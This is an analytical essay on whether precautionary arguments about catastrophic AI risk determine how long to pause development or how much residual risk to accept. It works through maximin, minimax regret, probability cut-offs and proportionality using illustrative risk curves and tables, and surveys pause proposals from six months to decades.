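# Whether precautionary arguments about AI say how much delay or safety margin to buy

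## What the arguments claim and the three quantities they leave to be set

Precautionary arguments about AI start from the possibility that an advanced AI system could cause an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. They conclude that governments or companies should slow AI development, pause it, or let it proceed only on evidence of safety. These arguments derive from the precautionary principle in environmental and health policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the principle's basic idea as "better safe than sorry", meaning that we should act against a possible harm even when it is uncertain.

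In late 2026, people who feared catastrophe from AI disagreed about how cautious to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejected a pause and proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would hold back AI much smarter than humans for "potentially decades".

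### The argument in premises

Most of these positions rest on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI may cause an irreversible disaster.
2. The probability of that disaster is unknown, or is high enough that nobody should neglect it.
3. Delaying development, or attaching safety conditions to it, would lower that probability.
4. Therefore governments and developers should restrain the development of advanced AI.

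The view behind it is catastrophe-focused precaution: a credible threat of irreversible disaster justifies protective action before anyone knows its probability.

Many experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more, and defenders use this estimate to support the premise about probability in two ways. Tokson (2024), a law professor, accepts in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that nobody can calculate the risk precisely. He treats the estimate as a best guess and notes that governments already act on best guesses about pandemics and climate change. Scher and colleagues take the 10 percent more or less at face value and point out that the nuclear industry adopts strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely.

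*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for delay on the grounds that safety research takes time, and that developers will fail if they lack the time at each stage to make the next stage safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, says that opponents of delay who admit such scenarios are realistic are planning to die in those scenarios.

The claim that delay lowers the risk needs more support than it usually gets. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running a model of a given capability, which accumulates each month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Slowing down adds months of exposure to existing models and leaves the danger of the advance unchanged, unless safety researchers use the extra months to reduce both. In *Agreements Have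 a Clock*, a 2026 paper built on the same kind of risk model, the benefit of delay therefore depends on whether safety research reduces the danger by more than the extra exposure adds. The timing of the delay also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

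Even if all of a precautionary argument's premises are true, either a six-week hold on one training run or a treaty that lasts until 2060 could satisfy its conclusion. The premises give no reason to prefer one over the other, since they include no figure for how much risk a month of delay removes and no mention of what would be lost by waiting.

Published versions of the argument also leave out how much precaution to take. Tokson appeals to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and ends by recommending "meaningful regulation". Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule beside the stakes of regulating it too little. If Grace is right, a government knows to err toward too much regulation, but not by how much. Tokson's opponents in that exchange, however, wanted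 policymakers to ignore catastrophic risks that nobody can quantify, and an argument for some precaution is enough to answer them. It isn't enough for people who already agree to slow down, because they have to decide how much.

### Delay, assurance and residual risk

Call the amount of protection bought the margin. A government that accepts the argument has to set it in terms of three quantities.

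The length of delay is the time between when a developer could take a step, such as training or releasing a stronger model, and when it does. The figure written into a rule can be a poor guide to the actual delay. Lifland estimates that holding back a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

Required assurance is how strong the evidence, and the confidence in it, must be before decision-makers let the step go ahead. Lifland wants "high confidence" that developers know how to build dangerous systems safely. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to expect safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

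Residual risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains when development or deployment goes ahead. Amodei believes the right choices can make it very small. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, which doesn't settle whether a lower probability would be acceptable. The AI Futures Project has offered 1 percent existential risk per company per month as an example figure.

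These quantities depend on one another through safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. An invented case shows how. Suppose that launching an advanced system today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that the risk falls at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year while developers wait. After t years it is

p(t) = 0.2 e^(−0.2t)

Both numbers are illustrative, not estimates. On this curve, the risk falls to 16.4 percent after one year of waiting, 7.4 percent after five and 2.7 percent after ten. The risk halves about every three and a half years.

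The formula also runs backwards. To bring the risk down to a target p*, developers must wait ln(0.2/p*)/0.2 years. So a government that will accept a 1 percent risk has chosen a delay of 15 years, whether or not any date appears in the law, and a government that will wait only two years has accepted a risk of 13.4 percent. The rate of progress matters as much as the target does:

| Residual risk accepted | Delay if risk falls 10% a year | Delay if risk falls 20% a year | Delay if risk falls 40% a year |
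|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 years | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 5% | 13.9 years | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 1% | 30.0 years | 15.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.1% | 53.0 years | 26.5 years | 13.2 years |

The level of assurance matters because nobody observes the true rate at which risk falls. A regulator has to assume a rate, and the surer it wants to be that the residual risk is below 1 percent, the slower the rate it must assume. If it believes the rate is 20 percent a year but cannot rule out 10 percent, it must wait 30 years instead of 15 to be certain, unless evidence that arrives during the wait resolves the uncertainty sooner. Gan's regulator faces this problem because a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of safety productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. Gan also points out that nobody has measured safety productivity in units of hazard. Two people who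 agree on how much risk is tolerable can therefore still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

### Hazard rates

The running example treats catastrophe as a single risk taken at launch. Other models and some proposals describe a danger that builds up month by month. These require a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

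Hazards add up over time, unlike probabilities. The chance of getting through one short interval without the harm is one minus a small hazard. Multiplying many such chances together gives e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum over the whole period, so the probability that the harm happens at some point is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of about 11 percent. The two figures are nearly equal at that level, but the gap widens as the cumulative hazard grows. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent, which is the AI Futures Project's figure for loss of control when development runs at full speed. Twice that hazard gives 94 percent.

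A risk ceiling, meaning a fixed upper limit on the hazard, does not determine the total risk unless the hazard's duration is also fixed. If developers operated at a ceiling of 1 percent a month for five years, the cumulative hazard would be 0.6 and the probability of catastrophe would be 45 percent.

The background hazard is the rate at which death or disaster continues to occur while advanced AI is delayed. Carlsmith puts ordinary mortality at about 0.75 percent a year, so the average person would have a 7 percent chance of dying during a ten-year delay.

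### The indeterminacy critique

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general objection to precaution long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that the strong form of the principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between, because each creates some risk. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he wrote that the principle does not help anyone identify "when, and how much" protection makes sense.

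The indeterminacy critique is that a precautionary argument can be sound in every premise, and so support acting, without establishing how much action to take. Critics tend to combine three complaints in this critique, which need to be separated because a good reply to one may not answer another.

The mildest criticism is that no number follows from the argument. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's criticism to AI, saying that the precautionary principle offers no guidance on the proper level of precaution and adds no certainty to the weighing of risks and benefits. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle's advice depends on whether a decision-maker considers models one at a time or together. One more slightly stronger model adds very little to the risk of extinction, so a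 decision-maker who considers it alone will find no call for caution, but the principle probably recommends caution when all such models are considered together. The principle doesn't specify which approach to take, and its threshold is also vague. The argument therefore may not settle even when a delay should begin, let alone when it should end.

Defenders of the precautionary principle have largely conceded that it does not set the size of the safety margin. A report by COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, describes the principle as "not a decision algorithm" (quoted in *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station Radiofrequency Exposures*). That is a fair reply if the principle is meant to stop governments from ignoring a threat, but somebody else still has to work out how large the margin should be.

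A harsher complaint is that the argument does specify a delay, but an absurd one, because it implies that we should never build. If any credible chance of irreversible disaster is enough to forbid a launch, no delay is long enough, because the risk on the curve above keeps halving and never reaches zero. Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that some people think even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation would warrant an indefinite moratorium. But that threshold alone doesn't make the moratorium indefinite. In the running example, the risk drops below one in ten after three and a half years, and a rule that forbade only risks above that level would then allow a launch.

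Few advocates of restraint demand zero risk. The COMEST report disclaims that demand, and Scher and colleagues want to hold back superintelligence only until the critical alignment problems are solved. The complaint does apply to some of the standards that advocates set for ending a pause. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, objects that some of these standards require something like formal proof or overwhelming consensus, and treat a pause as worthwhile even at a risk of 1 percent or less, regardless of how fast safety is improving. When progress is slow, such a standard comes close to a permanent ban.

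The remaining objection, and the hardest to answer, is that precautionary arguments give a number only after somebody supplies the costs and benefits, and the number then seems to come from those rather than from precaution. Bostrom's models weigh the risk of launching against the deaths that continue during a delay. The best delay ranges from zero to a few years to never launching, depending on the starting risk and the speed of safety progress. Carlsmith likewise holds that a decision to pause or resume must depend on the marginal costs and benefits of further delay.

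In the running example, the first year of waiting removes 3.6 percentage points of risk and the tenth removes only 0.6. As a first approximation, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year removes more risk than people or civilisation face from other causes in that year. If the comparison is with individual deaths, which Carlsmith puts at 0.75 percent a year, the wait should end after eight or nine years. If it is with the background risk to civilisation's survival, which Carlsmith assumes is 0.1 percent a year, the wait should last about 18 years. The AI risk and the research are the same in both cases, so the extra decade comes entirely from a judgment about whose interests count, which the precautionary argument as stated does not include.

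A defender can still try to set the residual risk without weighing tradeoffs, by borrowing a standard from an industry that already has one. The comparison with nuclear power suggests this approach. It would give a length of delay once someone named the acceptable probability and defended a figure for safety productivity.

### What would count as an answer

A single number would answer the critique, but too little is known about the rate of safety progress for anyone to insist on one. A range would be enough if it excluded something that people actually propose. "At least three years" would meet that test, but "longer than a week and shorter than a century" would not, because it is compatible with every position in the 2026 dispute.

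Guidance can also be definite without specifying a length of time. A stopping test sets the assurance required before restraint ends and lets the delay last as long as necessary. In *Mitigating pause failures*, the campaign group PauseAI proposes a pause of "indeterminate length" that ends when there is broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely.

Such a test gives guidance only if observers with the same evidence would mostly agree on whether developers had passed it. Broad consensus partly meets this condition, since a survey could measure it once somebody settled whom to ask, what to ask them and what share of them must agree. "High confidence" is further from meeting it, because it doesn't specify whose confidence counts or how high it must be. A test can also be clear but impossible to pass. "Launch when the risk is zero" is unambiguous, but the risk never reaches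 zero on the curve in the running example.

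## What principles against catastrophe say about quantity

After arguing that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, Sunstein proposed a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophes. It relies on maximin, the decision rule that Tokson later applied to AI. Sunstein's principle should be the version of precaution most likely to withstand his own complaint about "when, and how much".

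### The principles and their conditions

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, proposed the Anti-Catastrophe Principle for cases in which a catastrophe is possible but nobody can assign it a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known. Sunstein wrote that regulators in such cases might do best to follow maximin and eliminate the worst of the worst-case scenarios. The chapter discusses margins of safety separately, for risks that are not potentially catastrophic. Under the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators would eliminate the worst scenario rather than choose the size of a safety margin.

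*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives a broader version, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst-case scenarios whenever catastrophic outcomes are possible. Sunstein offers three reasons, which have different implications for how much precaution to take. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, meaning its size multiplied by its probability. Correcting that mistake shows how much to spend, at least in principle, because the expected loss sets an upper limit. The second is that politicians put off precautions whose costs fall now and whose benefits arrive in the distant future. This is a reason to do more than they otherwise would, but it doesn't specify how much more. The third is the difference between risk and uncertainty, which leads back to maximin.

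The philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out when maximin is a reasonable rule. He gives the example of a choice between two gambles. In one, the chooser either receives $100 or gets shot. In the other, the chooser receives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the $50 gamble, which looks sensible if the chooser knows nothing about the odds. Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probabilities must be unknown or very insecure, the decision-makers must care relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes. The threats must also be realistic.

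Gardiner compares following this principle to buying insurance, but a buyer must still decide how much cover to take, and Gardiner's conditions determine only when a catastrophe deserves priority. Steel raises a more damaging objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. When the conditions hold, the decision is so easy that rules which usually conflict with maximin agree with it, so such cases give very little guidance on what to do when precaution requires large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner that draws on the practices of navigators, argues that precautions don't fall on a single scale from weak to strong. If that is right, there may be no general answer to how much precaution to take, though there could still be one to how many years to delay.

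### Maximin on a menu of delays

Suppose a government can launch advanced AI now, after one year, after five years, after twenty years, or never. In the running example, the risk at launch falls from 20 percent today to 0.4 percent after twenty years. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, and extinction is the worst outcome of launching at any of the four dates. Those four options therefore tie despite the fall in risk, and "never" beats them all.

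Maximin sets the delay at infinity, but only if never building advanced AI has a better worst case than every other option, and it might not. A world without advanced AI could suffer some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, that AI would have prevented. It could also stagnate permanently, leaving humanity with poverty and disease that AI would have ended.

The risk of permanent stagnation is easier to dismiss when the proposed policy is a temporary pause, but temporary restrictions sometimes become permanent. Germany's government meant its 2011 moratorium on nuclear power to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every plant. Critics of an indefinite AI ban add that because computing keeps getting cheaper, enforcing a ban for many decades might require a worldwide surveillance state, whose effects on institutions could outlast the ban.

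Someone who thinks the main harm of extinction is the loss of a vast future may consider stagnation almost as bad, since it loses much of that future too. Someone who thinks mainly of the people who would die will rate extinction far worse. If stagnation is replaced by another disaster that kills everyone, the worst cases are identical and all five options tie.

Decision theorists sometimes break ties of this kind by comparing the next-worst outcomes. Apart from extinction, the only possible result of a launch here is success, and success today is better than success in twenty years because people get the benefits sooner. Breaking the tie this way therefore reverses the advice and favors launching at once. Depending on how a government describes a future without AI, it can use maximin to support a permanent ban or an immediate launch, or find that maximin leaves its options tied.

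Tokson's argument has the same problem. Tokson holds that a regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, and he calls SB 1047, a Californian bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models, a small step in the right direction. But a law that makes extinction less likely, without making it impossible, does not change the worst case. Under strict maximin, SB 1047 therefore ranks equally with having no law. The reason to support the bill is that it lowers the probability of disaster, which maximin ignores. Tokson also allows that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it impedes outweigh AI's harms. He reaches a firm conclusion about whether to regulate now or wait and see, but leaves the amount of regulation to that estimate.

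A defender could rank options by the probability of catastrophe instead of by the worst outcome. The philosophers Steel, Bartha and DesRoches have developed a rule of this kind. As Stefánsson (2024) explains it in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, the option with the lower probability of catastrophe always ranks higher, and ordinary costs and benefits matter only if the probabilities are equal. This rule can justify SB 1047, but it also ranks a five-year delay above one year, twenty years above five, and a permanent delay above them all, however much is lost by waiting. Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could outweigh any chance of catastrophe, but he accepts that people may often be justified in using the rule when they know too little to calculate anything better.

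The result changes when waiting carries its own catastrophic risk. One example is the background risk to civilisation of 0.1 percent a year that Carlsmith assumed, if advanced AI would eliminate that risk.

| Option | Risk from AI at launch | Total risk of catastrophe, including the background hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20% | 20% |
| Wait 1 year | 16.4% | 16.5% |
| Wait 5 years | 7.4% | 7.8% |
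| Wait 20 years | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Never launch | 0% | approaches 100% over the millennia |

"Never" is now the worst option. The government would choose twenty years from the menu, or about 18 years, as before, if it could pick any date. It reaches this figure by comparing one catastrophe with another, without trading either against ordinary goods. No other rule based purely on avoiding catastrophe comes as close to fixing a margin. But the government needs a number for each danger and a rate at which research reduces the danger from AI, and it must assume that AI would end the background risk. Sunstein's principle is for people who lack such numbers.

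### Ignoring small probabilities

Nobody can guard against every imaginable disaster, especially since a precaution might itself lead to one. Most defenders of principles against catastrophe therefore require that a disaster be at least minimally plausible. Hopster, a philosopher at the University of Twente, lists several names for this requirement, including Gardiner's "realistic outcomes" and Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Others call it a de minimis requirement, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

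If the requirement is a numerical cut-off, it repairs maximin. Suppose the government ignores any catastrophe with a probability below 1 percent. In the running example, extinction no longer counts as a possible outcome of any launch after 15 years, so "never" loses its advantage over those launches. With a cut-off of 0.1 percent, this happens after 26.5 years. On the five-option menu, a government with the 1 percent cut-off waits twenty years. With the 0.1 percent cut-off, twenty years is too short, so the government chooses "never" again.

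The cut-off determines the length of the delay, with each tenfold reduction adding eleven and a half years. Maximin does not help to choose the cut-off. Neither does the original purpose of the requirement, which was to exclude fanciful scenarios, because a 1 percent chance of extinction is not fanciful in the way that an invented doomsday story is.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, even when it is all but certain not to happen. In the running example, waiting steadily lowers the probability of catastrophe, but the threat remains plausible until researchers find a reason to think its mechanism would not work. A regulator who waits for such a reason could wait much longer than 26.5 years.

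Martin Peterson, another philosopher, proposed a rule that amounts to a probability cut-off of zero. It rules out any option that has any chance of an outcome worse than a set level. That rules out every launch date. If permanent stagnation or some other disaster is bad enough to count, it also rules out never launching, and the government has no options left.

A higher cut-off can fail in the same way. Steel points out that the harm done by a precaution may also pass the cut-off. In the running example, with a 1 percent cut-off, any delay shorter than 15 years leaves too much risk from AI. But with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, any delay longer than about ten years carries more than a 1 percent chance of some other catastrophe. Every option therefore carries a risk of catastrophe that passes the cut-off, and maximin again produces a tie.

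Letting the principle tolerate some risk also raises a logical difficulty. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers two ways to do this and proves that each violates a condition he thinks any good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet. The proofs assume that ordinary benefits can make up for some increase in catastrophic risk.

One way is to overlook small differences in risk. Suppose the government overlooks differences of less than half a percentage point. In the running example, waiting a month never lowers the risk by more than a third of a point, so the government prefers to launch today rather than next month and get the benefits sooner. For the same reason, it prefers next month to the month after, and so on for five years. But it also prefers waiting five years to launching today, because that lowers the risk by 12.6 points, too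 much to overlook, so its preferences are circular.

The other is to accept any risk below a fixed level. This avoids the circle, but decisions that are acceptable one at a time can be unacceptable as a group. Ten launches that each carry a 0.9 percent risk all fall below a 1 percent limit, yet together they carry an 8.6 percent chance of catastrophe if the risks are independent. Vredenburgh raised much the same worry about judging models one at a time. Stefánsson says a planner could avoid the problem only by evaluating together every policy or product they will ever consider, which nobody can do. Steel responds to these results by rejecting some of the conditions. That keeps the principle coherent on its own terms but doesn't settle where to set the limit.

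### Caring little for what is given up

Gardiner's condition about gains, which allows precaution only where people give up little that they care about, is a poor fit for choosing how long to delay AI. The condition concerns gains above a guaranteed minimum, and never building advanced AI is the only option that guarantees anything against an AI catastrophe. A one-year pause may sacrifice little, but it leaves most of the risk in place. Never building advanced AI removes the risk but gives up everything the technology could do for people. A government can therefore meet Gardiner's conditions in full only if it cares little about those benefits.

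Sunstein calls the general form of this problem triviality. People should pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if they can, but the precautions they argue about cost a great deal. He notes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, describes "miracles" (extraordinarily high payoffs of low or unknown probability) as a possible mirror image of worst cases. A government that lets an unknown chance of disaster decide its policy needs a reason to ignore possible miracles.

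On a looser reading, the condition caps the delay at the point where its total cost no longer counts as small. The length then depends on a judgment about what counts as small. Someone who accepts at most an extra 1 percent chance of dying during the wait would stop after about 16 months, while someone less worried by the cost might go on for decades. Jonathan Aldred, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, reads the condition as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that reading, every cost is small beside extinction, so there is no cap and the government's answer is again "never".

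Economists have a harsher objection to maximin, which they first raised against Rawls. They say that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it, because most people will accept a tiny chance of disaster for a large enough gain. Sunstein thinks this is a mistake because it assumes that the chooser has probabilities and ignores them, and under Knightian uncertainty the chooser has none. He concedes that the objection has force when people know the range in which a probability lies. If everyone knew that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, maximin could still require almost any sacrifice to eliminate it.

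Tokson and Sunstein differ on which of these situations fits AI. Tokson argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of its components: that developers build superintelligent AI, that they fail to align it, and that a displaced humanity then dies out. Each component has precedents that can inform a guess. This is a good answer to people who say that nobody can estimate the risk, but it undercuts his use of maximin, since anyone who has the three estimates has no reason to adopt a rule that ignores them. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10 percent or 60 percent, which strengthens the case for maximin. But he also thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually name at least a range.

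### Counting both kinds of loss

Minimax regret applies to the same kind of uncertainty and takes forgone gains into account. For each way the world might turn out, the decision-maker works out how far each option falls short of the best one available. That shortfall is the option's regret. The decision-maker then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Minimax regret can contradict maximin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and adding iron acetate might save it, fail or prove unnecessary. The treatment would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. But the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax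 regret favours treatment. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Steel objects that the precautionary principle cannot be identical to both rules, since they contradict each other.

To use minimax regret on the menu of delays, someone has to put sizes on the losses. Suppose each year of delay costs 1 unit, a catastrophe costs 100, and never building advanced AI costs 70. The government does not know whether AI is already safe to launch, will become safe after 4 or 15 years of research, or will never be safe. The regrets are then as follows:

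| Option | Safe now | Safe after 4 years | Safe after 15 years | Never safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 95 | 80 | 30 | 95 |
| Wait 1 year | 1 | 95 | 80 | 30 | 95 |
| Wait 5 years | 5 | 0 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Wait 20 years | 20 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Never launch | 70 | 65 | 50 | 0 | 70 |

Under minimax regret, then, the government should wait twenty years. The rule gives a finite delay without using any probabilities, which maximin could not do. But the answer changes with the inputs. If the loss from never building AI is only 40 units, the rule gives "never". If the loss is 30 units from a catastrophe and 28 from never building AI, it gives five years. With the original losses, it also gives five years if the government is sure that four years of research will be enough. All these numbers are invented, and a real government would have to defend its own.

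Sunstein agrees that the sizes of the losses matter. He returned to maximin in 2024, with AI among his examples, and argued that the case for following it depends on how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad outcomes, and on how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out at 10 or −5, and another at 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is less bad. If the extra point of loss hardly matters and the extra gain does, a regulator has good reason to take the second. If the extra point of loss is a matter of life and death, the regulator should follow maximin. Officials can often make this comparison without probabilities, so they can still roughly balance costs and benefits, as long as they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

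He also worries that a society facing ten or twenty uncertain catastrophes could, by following maximin case by case, spend everything it has on eliminating one of them and have nothing left for very bad hazards it knows are likely. Maximin gives no rule for dividing a budget, which is a serious gap if AI is one of several such dangers.

Sunstein still considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics and climate change, when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions. This answers whether to act, but how strong the measures should be depends on the balancing, and in the hardest cases he thinks somebody has to make a judgment that decision theory cannot supply. His advice about waiting also doesn't transfer directly to AI, because by "wait and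 learn" he means putting off regulation, while a pause in AI development is itself a way to wait and learn.

When officials do know a range, Sunstein suggests breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should go ahead even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall.

The same method can set a minimum delay. Suppose regulators know that the risk starts at 20 percent but know only that it falls by somewhere between 10 and 40 percent a year, and they judge a year of delay to be as bad as one percentage point of catastrophe risk. The first year of waiting is worthwhile because it removes at least 1.9 points at any rate in the range. The next four years are also worthwhile, but the sixth might not be, because at the fastest rate it removes only 0.9 points. The regulators should therefore wait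 at least five years, which rules out a pause of a few months.

This result depends on how narrow the range is. If the regulators cannot exclude a rate of 5 percent a year, even the first year might remove slightly less than one point, and the analysis no longer guarantees that any delay is worthwhile. Sunstein acknowledges that breakeven analysis cannot help under pure Knightian uncertainty. So the method gives a quantity in just the cases where his Anti-Catastrophe Principle does not strictly apply, since that principle assumes that nobody can assign probabilities.

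### Proportionality

Steel's proportionality requirement is the most developed attempt to build an amount into the principle itself. Roughly, the aggressiveness of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel makes this precise with two tests. The first, consistency, requires that the version of the principle that supports a precaution not also count against it. The second, efficiency, is that decision-makers should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first.

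Proportionality is one part of Steel's principle. Any usable version has to specify what harm counts, how much evidence of it decision-makers need, and what precaution they should then take. Under one version he favours, which Boyer (2019) quotes in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, decision-makers should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to catastrophe.

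Applied to the menu, this version clearly supports some restraint on AI. The consistency test then requires the government to ask whether there is a plausible mechanism by which a delay could also lead to catastrophe. Steel thinks climate policy passes this test, because an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which is not a catastrophe. A one-year pause in AI probably passes for the same reason. "Never" may well fail, because it could leave the world in permanent stagnation or exposed to a disaster that AI would have prevented. This version therefore improves on maximin, which could reject "never" only if the worst case under "never" was as bad as extinction.

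The efficiency test favors shorter delays. If the only requirement is that the government "significantly restricts" AI, the least costly delay among the options is one year, and a month might be enough. In Steel's procedure, a safety target keeps the precaution from shrinking to a token measure. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, decision-makers first choose a target and define harm as a failure to meet it. They then set the evidence requirement as low as they can without making the principle contradict itself, and take the least costly precaution that the principle supports.

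If the target is a residual risk of 1 percent, launching now, waiting one year and waiting five years all fail to meet it. Waiting twenty years and never launching both meet it, and the efficiency test selects the twenty-year wait. If the government can choose any date, the test selects a wait of exactly fifteen years. Proportionality therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit. It rules out a five-year wait as too short and a thirty-year wait as wasteful. None of the unrepaired rules could set both limits. But both limits follow from the target, and a stricter target would move them.

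Steel acknowledges that the most basic part of his principle, that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, does not determine whether the limit for arsenic in drinking water should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. Boyer, who largely admires Steel's book, concludes that applying the proposal requires discussion and value judgments.

The consistency test also depends on a judgment about what counts as a catastrophe. A reviewer of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel never makes this clear, or explains how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. This matters little for the carbon tax, because a few percent of output is not a catastrophe on any ordinary view, but it could decide the outcome for AI. The twenty-year delay is the cheapest option that meets the 1 percent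 target, yet it fails the consistency test if twenty years without the medicines AI might have produced would be a health catastrophe. It passes if that would be a heavy but bearable loss.

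## How long a pause the proposals ask for

Steel's procedure gives a length of delay only after somebody has chosen a safety target. People who campaign for slower AI development usually leave the target vague, and either publish a length of time or refuse to name one. Their documents are the most direct record of how much delay people think the danger justifies, and some of the documents give reasons.

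### From six months to decades

The best-known request, also one of the shortest, came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In an open letter, it asked developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. According to *Pause Debate*, an online overview of the controversy, pause advocates wanted time to develop safety standards and ways of evaluating models. Those aims are a reason to pause, but they don't settle for how long, since the work could take three months or three years.

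Later advocates who name a figure ask for much more. *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes that nobody develop superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would use the time to build international institutions that can withstand geopolitical rivalry, and researchers would use it to develop the science of AI that humans can control. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that its authors offer as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

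Other advocates decline to name a figure. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, PauseAI insists that its proposed pause, which has no fixed length, is different from the six-month pause in the open letter. Its argument for starting at once comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who advises anyone facing an uncertain deadline to act as if it were the earliest possible one. His advice is about when to begin and gives no length.

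Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a treaty in 2025 that also has no time limit. In their book of that year, which Scher and colleagues quote, they argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. If they are right, the risk would stay close to certainty until researchers replaced those techniques or understood them far better, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Delay by itself would therefore not reduce the risk, whereas in the running example it does.

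Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, give the fullest defence of a long halt. They argue that alignment is probably a hard technical problem and that it is also hard to be confident a solution works. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, they argue, governments would want "at least years" to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. World leaders could also end a long agreement early if they came to think a shorter halt was acceptable. On the exact length, Scher and colleagues tell those leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different pauses, which concedes the indeterminacy critique.

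The two positions that dominated the argument in late 2026, Amodei's "extra year or two" and Lifland's "many years", are also far apart.

| Proposal | Length | Reason offered | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months | Time to write safety standards | The date, at the earliest |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | 20 years | Time to build institutions, then the science | Scientific foundations for AI under human control |
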